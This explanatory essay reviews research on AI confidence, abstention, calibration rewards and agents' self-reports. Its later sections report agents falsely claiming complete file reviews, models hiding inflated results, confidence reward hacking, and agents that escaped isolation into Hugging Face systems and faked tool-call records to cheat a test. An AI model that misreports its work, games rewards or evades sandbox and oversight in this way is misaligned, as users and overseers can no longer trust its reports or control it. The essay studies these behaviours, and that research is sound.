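Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% at the cautious extreme to 53.7% at the bold one. If it answered all the same questions again at the bold extreme, and its answers didn't change, it got about 51% of the additional questions right. Gemma was therefore skipping many questions that it could answer nearly as well as the ones it attempted. Its confidence was a weak guide to accuracy, so even a perfect confidence threshold would have let many wrong answers through.

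The researchers conclude that Gemma's confidence causes it to answer or abstain, but the direction they used for steering may represent more than confidence. The direction is the difference between 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma's average probability for its best answer was 64% in the first group and 29% in the second, but its probability for abstaining also differed, at 12% and 27%. Adding the direction could increase Gemma's confidence in its answer, make it more likely to answer at any given level of confidence, or both.

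A further analysis, meant to separate these possibilities, attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But it measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The measured shift in confidence is therefore almost the same thing as the change in choice it is meant to explain. A contestant who stopped worrying about penalties would show the same shift without becoming any surer of the answers.

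A cleaner test would take the steering direction from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, and compare questions with high and low confidence. If that direction also changed how often the model abstained, willingness to answer would be a less likely explanation.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident should answer whenever the threshold is below 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half of the time when the threshold was about 46%. Gemma reached that rate at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%.

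This extra caution may have been partly reasonable, because the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is more attractive than leaving a question blank.

Whether Gemma abstained depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it rarely abstained even when the threshold was high. The researchers had another model write 20 new versions and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time the threshold was 100%. Rewording the instructions can't have changed Gemma's knowledge of prizewinners, so it must have changed how Gemma used its confidence or whether it followed the instructions at all.

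### A rating that predicts abstention better than accuracy

The finding closest to a readiness signal is that verbal confidence ratings helped predict which questions a model would skip, even after controlling for token probabilities. They did so even though, in all four models, they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did.

| Model | AUROC for right against wrong answers: token probability | AUROC: verbal confidence | Fit to abstention: token probability | Fit: verbal confidence | Fit: both |
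|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

(The last three columns give a statistic called pseudo-R², where higher values mean better predictions. They include the same controls for difficulty, topic and search results.)

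The most striking case is Gemma, whose verbal ratings were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones but predicted abstention better than its token probabilities did. This matches one sign of readiness in human confidence reports, that confidence predicts commitment more strongly than its link to correctness would explain.

The ratings can't simply describe the decision to abstain, because the models gave them before abstaining was an option. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues suggest that the ratings come from a second-order evaluation of the answer, which fits the signal Gemma forms just after finishing an answer. Such an evaluation can be sincere but inaccurate. A model that misjudges its chance of being right will skip the wrong questions, even if its readiness to answer has no effect on its confidence.

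Another possibility is that the same general caution both lowers a model's ratings and makes it abstain. Gemma's activations hint at something like this. The researchers recorded them just before its first-phase answers and used them to predict which questions it would later skip. The predictions still worked after the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence (AUROC 0.77), and question difficulty and topic explained little of what remained. The remaining signal doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a probe for correctness added nothing to the prediction. The researchers leave open what it is.

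Readiness to answer is therefore a plausible but unproven part of these models' verbal confidence. Researchers could test this by varying the penalty for a wrong answer and asking the model to rate its confidence in the same answer each time. The rating should fall as the penalty rises if it includes readiness, and stay the same if it only estimates correctness.

### How scoring sets the threshold

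A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise gives a model no reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that such tests help explain why models keep making up answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" on such a test.

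"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests of language models, including GPQA (graduate-level science) and SWE-bench (software repair). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit. A developer who uses these scores to choose between two versions of a model will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses.

Their remedy is to name a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With 1 point for a right answer and none for abstaining, the earlier rule *c*/(*b* + *c*) then makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, as in the earlier quiz example. (The paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

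GPT-4o's results in the abstention study show how much the scoring rule matters:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score when it answered all 1,000 questions | Score when it could abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 637 | 300 |
| 1 | 50% | 274 | 166 |
| 3 | 75% | −452 | −102 |

Abstaining cuts GPT-4o's score by more than half when wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of 3, abstaining improves the score, but GPT-4o would have done even better by leaving every question blank, because only 69% of its answers were right.

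Kalai and colleagues suggest adding stated thresholds to the main tests that developers already use, since a separate test of honesty is easy to ignore. The same model can do well at every threshold if the threshold is stated. Otherwise, the penalty for wrong answers determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. However, in the fourth phase of the abstention study, models from 2024 and 2025 followed stated thresholds only loosely.

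Kalai and colleagues show that many tests reward guessing, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules, so we can't tell from their work how much of any model's overconfidence comes from those tests.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because it penalizes a model more when the model gave a lower probability to the text that came next. Suppose a statement is true 70% of the time in some context. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a model that gives it a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.76, so training pushes the model back towards 70%. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right does not correct the model's probabilities in this way.

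In 2023, OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured this using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The confidence a model expresses in words can be calibrated differently.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how the reward used in training affects the confidence a model states. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They rewarded one version of the model only for right answers, and another for both right answers and accurate confidence. They then tested both versions on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets.

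| Reward in training | Trained task: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the trained task, rewarding only right answers reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that was already far too high. After training, the model got 37% of questions wrong and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have the same calibration error and AUROC.

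On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed but the calibration error rose. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from about 93% to nearly 100%. This dissociation between confidence and accuracy came from training in which the reward did not depend on the confidence rating.

In a later paper, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found that this kind of reinforcement learning makes models too confident in their wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration and that developers have to train for it.

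Training on people's preferences may push in the same direction. Developers often replace human raters with reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, wrong answers usually scored higher than versions of the same answers that expressed uncertainty. In 12 of 16 combinations, wrong answers that expressed no uncertainty scored higher, more often than not, than right answers that did. The paper's correction to the reward models removed most of the penalty for expressing uncertainty.

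Models still often sound sure when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) examined the wording models used when nobody asked how confident they were. The models expressed doubt in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so doubt was a real but weak sign of error (AUROC 0.56).

### Rewards for accurate confidence

The reward that Damani and colleagues used is

(1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)²

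where the outcome is also 1 or 0. The second part is the Brier score, the same squared penalty that rewarded people for honest ratings in the grip-squeezing experiment. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81. The model gets the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right.

Small changes to this formula can make a deliberate mistake score higher than an honest attempt. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly and reports 40% confidence. Under the original reward, it scores 0.16 points on average. If the developer doubles the penalty for inaccurate confidence, the average falls to −0.08. The model could then do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

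Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They found that it can happen when models train on ordinary question sets with such rewards, and that rewards without the flaw resist it. A reward for calibration alone has the same problem, because a model can easily rate its confidence accurately when its answer is certainly wrong.

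Tan and colleagues also prove that the sound rewards are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Stating 80% confidence is like entering every quiz with a threshold below 80% and abstaining from the others. Damani and colleagues' reward averages the scores from all these quizzes, giving more weight to those with low thresholds. Under this reward, a confidence report is also a policy for when to answer, and the best policy is to report the real probability of being correct.

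Some rewards in this family penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalized less. A developer can therefore shift a model's stated confidence without changing what it knows, much as an experimenter can shift a person's threshold with payments.

Researchers disagree about whether to train accuracy and confidence together. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict during training and propose training them separately, which kept accuracy about as high as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Damani and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this conflict, because it describes only the best possible model, not the training that leads to it. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the combined reward lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one percentage point.

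Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model almost always gives a rating of 95%, it will rarely try 40%, so training has few chances to reinforce the lower rating even when it would earn more reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training models to use a wider range of ratings, based on how often their own sampled answers were right. This improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 sets of questions.

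### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Models trained to rate their confidence on one subject usually get better at rating it on others too, though they improve less. The combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* reduced calibration error to 0.03 on the trained task and to 0.21 on other tasks. An error of 0.21 is about half the pretrained model's, but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

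Part of the improvement came from having the model write about its uncertainty before rating an answer, but the reward mattered more. Without this writing, the model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.09 on the trained task, while the model trained only for right answers had an error of 0.34 even when prompted to discuss its uncertainty.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. They asked GPT-4.1-mini the same question many times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. They measured the model's average accuracy at each level of agreement and trained it to report that figure as its confidence. On school mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76.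 Accuracy stayed about the same, so easier questions or better answers can't explain the gain.

The researchers then tested the model on subjects that weren't in its training:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better in all three, though the gain for law wasn't statistically significant. Calibration got worse on common misconceptions, possibly because the model was trained to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy, and a model can repeat a popular mistake very consistently.

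The gains carried over less well to another task, in which the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to rate its confidence in single answers mostly didn't improve these comparisons, and training it on comparisons didn't improve its ratings. If both tasks used one general sense of confidence, training that improved access to it should have helped with both. Training on both tasks together gave GPT-4.1-mini its best results on new subjects, with a calibration error of 0.15 for both medicine and law. For Llama 3.1 70B, joint training improved ratings but not comparisons.

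Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) added a further level of self-assessment in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their models rated each sentence they wrote, then predicted how well those ratings would match the consistency of their answers. When a response's ratings matched better than average, it counted for up to twice as much in training, depending on how accurate the prediction was.

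They trained the models on 2,000 questions from one set and tested them on ten sets. On a scale where 1 means stated confidence perfectly matches the model's consistency, Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.83 with the new method. Standard training had helped on questions like those in the training set but hurt on many others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.77 after standard training and 0.84 with the new method. With the new method, both models scored well above GPT-5, which reached 0.61 even with special prompting.

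This score measures how well a model reports its own consistency, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer could score well by reporting full confidence. This matters because Althoubi found that reasoning can make a model's mistakes more alike. Liu and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate goal and also rewarded it in training.

None of these training studies checked whether a model with better confidence ratings also makes better decisions about when to answer. Researchers could test this by running the abstention experiment before and after training. If training improves only the ratings, the model should skip the same questions as before. If the model also uses the better ratings to decide when to answer, it should give up fewer right answers for each mistake it avoids.

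## Can language models judge their own abilities and finished work?

When a model abstains, it is judging a single question. But users also give models whole tasks, such as reviewing a company's code, which require two harder judgements. Before it starts, the model has to predict whether it will succeed, and afterwards it has to report whether it did.

People can predict their own performance well without self-knowledge. A student who expects to fail an exam in quantum mechanics will probably be right, but so would almost anyone else. The student would show self-knowledge by correctly predicting which questions they will do better or worse on than their classmates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes the similar point that a language model's confidence ratings can become more reliable when it gives lower ratings to questions that seem difficult, without reflecting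 any self-knowledge.

### Do models know themselves, or only what is hard?

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six sets, on subjects including general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replied yes or no, in most cases before trying to answer. For the general-knowledge set, the researchers removed the passage that contained the answer and asked the models whether they could answer without it.

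Moran and Whiting wanted to know how similar the models' judgements were, but an ordinary correlation can understate agreement between models that use different thresholds for saying yes. Suppose model A says yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B says yes to 50, all of them among A's 80. The correlation between their judgements is only 0.5, though they may be ranking the questions in the same order of difficulty, with B using a stricter threshold. The researchers therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how well two underlying rankings agree regardless of each model's threshold, and which is 1 in this example.

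They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden scales that could produce the correlations among the 20 models. If each model's confidence reflected its own particular knowledge, no single scale would explain much of the variation. On the general-knowledge questions, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models gave low confidence to largely the same questions and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. A single scale explained less of the variation for law and for a set of questions on many subjects. The method's assumptions failed for mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

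A shared scale could still be useful, because the models also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. But the confidence scale matched the performance scale only loosely. Their correlation was 0.59 on the general-knowledge questions, and it fell to 0.23 without the questions on which almost all the models agreed.

A second test compared the models in pairs. If their confidence reflects self-knowledge, a model that predicts it can answer a question should do better on it than one that predicts it can't. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the average was 0.037 for general knowledge. Even this small effect seems to have come from pairs in which one model was better overall, and it disappeared among models with similar accuracy. A strong model that usually predicts success will often beat a weak one that usually predicts failure, even if neither can tell which particular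 questions it will get right.

In an apparent exception, one set of mathematics problems had an average of 0.072 that didn't disappear among equally accurate models. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. Solving the problem first can still give a user a good forecast, but it takes about as much work as doing the task, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether to start a long one.

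These results don't conflict with the evidence that Gemma evaluates its answers, because Gemma had a finished answer to check. Yes-or-no judgements may also hide some self-knowledge. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure might both answer yes. Asking for a percentage could show a difference that the pairwise test misses. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) examined stated confidence in 33 models on a large set of exam-style questions. Across the group, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied professional knowledge and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. But the profiles of individual models were too unreliable to interpret with that number of questions, so small differences between models could easily go unnoticed.

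Moran and Whiting also asked a few models the same yes-or-no questions 20 times each, to get a finer measure of their confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. Averaging over many models also cancels out their individual errors, so a model's own judgements may still contain information about itself that the other models' judgements lack. Even so, a developer who wants to predict whether a model will succeed may do better to ask several models than to ask that one repeatedly.

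### Confidence that fits a character

A model's confidence may come partly from the way people write, rather than from knowledge of itself. Xu, Wen and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) by telling GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular age, gender or race. The models' stated confidence changed to match stereotypes about these people, but their accuracy stayed the same.

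This is a confidence-accuracy dissociation, and the models probably learned from human text how sure different people tend to sound. However, a model told to play a layperson may simply be following its instructions when it reports a layperson's doubts. The experiment shows that a role can change a model's confidence rating, but not how much of a model's usual confidence comes from the role developers train it to play, typically that of a knowledgeable assistant.

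### Before and after a task

People often overestimate how well they will do, but they usually lower their estimate after doing poorly. Cash and colleagues compared people with chatbots in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025), using versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from about 2023 and 2024. One task was to recognize 20 hand-drawn sketches. Gemini predicted it would recognize about ten, but on average it recognized fewer than one. Afterwards, it estimated that it had recognized about 14. ChatGPT also often failed to adjust its confidence to its past performance.

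Newer experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to those chatbots. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them open models from 2024 and 2025. In one experiment, 15 of the models received feedback on their answers in one subject and then bet points on new answers. For most of them, the bets hardly differed between that subject and an unrelated one.

The models also made poor forecasts. Wang wrote 112 tasks that each combined two of eight subjects, and asked the models how likely they were to get each task right. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right. (Wang also presents a "MIRROR gap" as evidence of overconfidence, but it is the difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely, so it doesn't measure confidence at all.)

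In the last experiment, the models worked on 597 tasks with two parts that needed different skills. For each part, they could go ahead, use a tool or ask for help. Wang counted how often a model went ahead in one of its weaker subjects and got the answer wrong:

| What the model was given | Weak-subject parts it attempted and got wrong |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in each subject | 60.5% |
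| Its scores and instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside system that enforced limits based on its scores | 14.3% |

Knowing their scores didn't lead the models to seek help where they needed it. Instructions helped somewhat, so part of the problem was that the models didn't act on the information by themselves. The large drop in the last row is partly due to the fact that a model can't fail at a task the system has passed to someone else. When Wang assumed that whoever took over would be right about half the time, overall success rose from 37% to 48%.

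These were constructed tasks, and there is less evidence about forecasts for work that takes hours or days. Wang cites a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that found systematic overconfidence on software repair. More studies have examined what agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) report after finishing.

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and report how they had done it. The 12 models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. One task was to check a billing service for security problems, and another was to check a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set. Nothing blocked the work, and the files were small enough to fit in each model's context.

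The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They were lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

| What happened | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| It left files unopened and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| It left files unopened and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
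| It left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

In 80% of the runs that left files unopened, the agent misled the user. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review gave their users no such warning, and they missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

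These figures come from five demanding tasks, so they don't show how often agents overstate their work in general. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made them harder for that model. Another model judged what each report claimed, but the record of which files the agents opened didn't depend on judgement.

Agents also overstate weak results. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips each to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol's method achieved about 15% of the gain of a method that human researchers had recently published, and Fable's produced no real improvement. In their write-ups, both models made their results look better than they were.

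The models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a new method is no better than the old one on average, but its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the old method's average by luck. Fable's write-up mentioned these repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from existing work.

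Later models still leave things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception".

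### Why would an agent overstate its work?

Suppose an agent opens 30 of 40 files and reports that it reviewed them all. This could happen for four reasons:

- **A wrong estimate.** The agent's own evaluation is that the review is complete, perhaps because a helper agent claimed to have read the other ten files.
- **A good estimate, poorly expressed.** The agent has information about the ten missing files in its activations or its reasoning, but this doesn't affect the wording of the report.
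- **A habit of declaring completion.** The agent has learned to end reviews by claiming that they are complete, whatever it has done.
- **A knowing misstatement.** The agent recognizes that ten files are missing and claims otherwise to make the user believe the review is complete.

Any of the four could produce the same false sentence, so we can't tell from the report alone which is responsible. Several causes may also work together. For instance, a habit of declaring completion could lead an agent to stop checking its work and end up with a wrong estimate.

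Researchers could test for a wrong estimate by stopping the agent just before it writes its report, copying the conversation and asking the copy how many files it has opened. They could also train a probe to detect unfinished work from the agent's activations. If neither method reveals the unfinished work, the estimate is probably wrong, and giving the agent better evidence about its work should correct the report.

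Some overstated reports look like honest mistakes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared the completion claims of four coding agents with the results of hidden tests and confirmed 13 overclaims. In one, the agent reported that its own test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests. The agent may have had no sign that anything was wrong. In another, the agent first stated that both functions were implemented, then disclosed that its tests were failing because a package was missing. It had the relevant information and partly reported it.

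Helper agents are another possible source of wrong estimates. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without checking them. But helpers can't be the main cause for the GPT models. In a further 1,200 runs with Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited helpers. Even without helpers, the GPT models misled the user in nearly all of their incomplete reviews. The record of which files they had opened was then in their own context, although a model may not use everything in its context.

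If a model has a good estimate but expresses it poorly, another way of reading that estimate should do better than the model's report. Steyvers and Peters stress this difference between what a model represents internally and what it expresses. Moran and Whiting found a possible example in judgements made before tasks. They trained a simple classifier on features of the questions and of the models' reasoning about whether they could answer them, such as the reasoning's length and how often it included words like "maybe" and "wait". On three of the six question sets, the classifier predicted success better than the models' own repeated yes-or-no judgements, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.47 for law. However, the classifier was trained on examples of success and failure, and features of the questions alone gave an AUROC of 0.66 for law, so some of its advantage came from identifying which questions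 tend to be hard.

OpenAI's result is also evidence against wrong estimates. General instructions don't identify the missing file, so if a model mentions the file because of them, it probably already had that information. The model may have expressed what it knew poorly, but a direct instruction might also stop a habit or a knowing misstatement.

If agents claim to have finished out of habit, their claims should depend little on how much work they have done. Consistent with this, Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. A very poor internal estimate of progress could produce the same pattern, so researchers would still need to measure that estimate separately.

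Training could plausibly create such a habit. Rewards for correct answers can encourage guessing, and a grader given only the final report may likewise reward a convincing claim of success. Even an accurate grader might not prevent this if the training tasks are easy. A model that finishes every task and reports it gets the same reward whether it has learned to report what it did or to declare completion every time. The difference appears only later, on long tasks, where claiming to have finished is as easy as before but finishing takes much more work.

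Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI's account of its earlier model o3, which made false claims about its actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reduced the false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work and still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model with different graders, some of which check the record of the model's actions, and then compare the copies' reports on equally unfinished work.

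To show that a model knowingly misstated something, researchers need evidence that it had the right information and that its reports depend on what it expects the reader to find out. They could test the second point by leaving the same files unopened in every run and telling the agent either that someone will compare its report with the record or that nobody can. If the agent's claims become more honest when it is told someone will check, but its private estimate stays the same, poor expression is an unlikely explanation. An automatic habit is also unlikely, unless the warning itself prompts a different habit.

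In the transcripts from Epoch AI's test, both models recognized that their repeated runs would falsely raise their scores, and Fable described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A simple mistake about the method is therefore unlikely. But recognizing the problem doesn't prove that either model left it out of the write-up to mislead. Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

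The strongest evidence that models knowingly misrepresent their work comes from an incident investigated in 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. As Smyth and colleagues recount, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their actions, so they tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Falsifying a record because someone may inspect it is hard to explain as a wrong estimate or clumsy wording. But these agents were already trying to cheat an evaluator, which is very different from an ordinary file review, where the cause of most false claims remains unknown.
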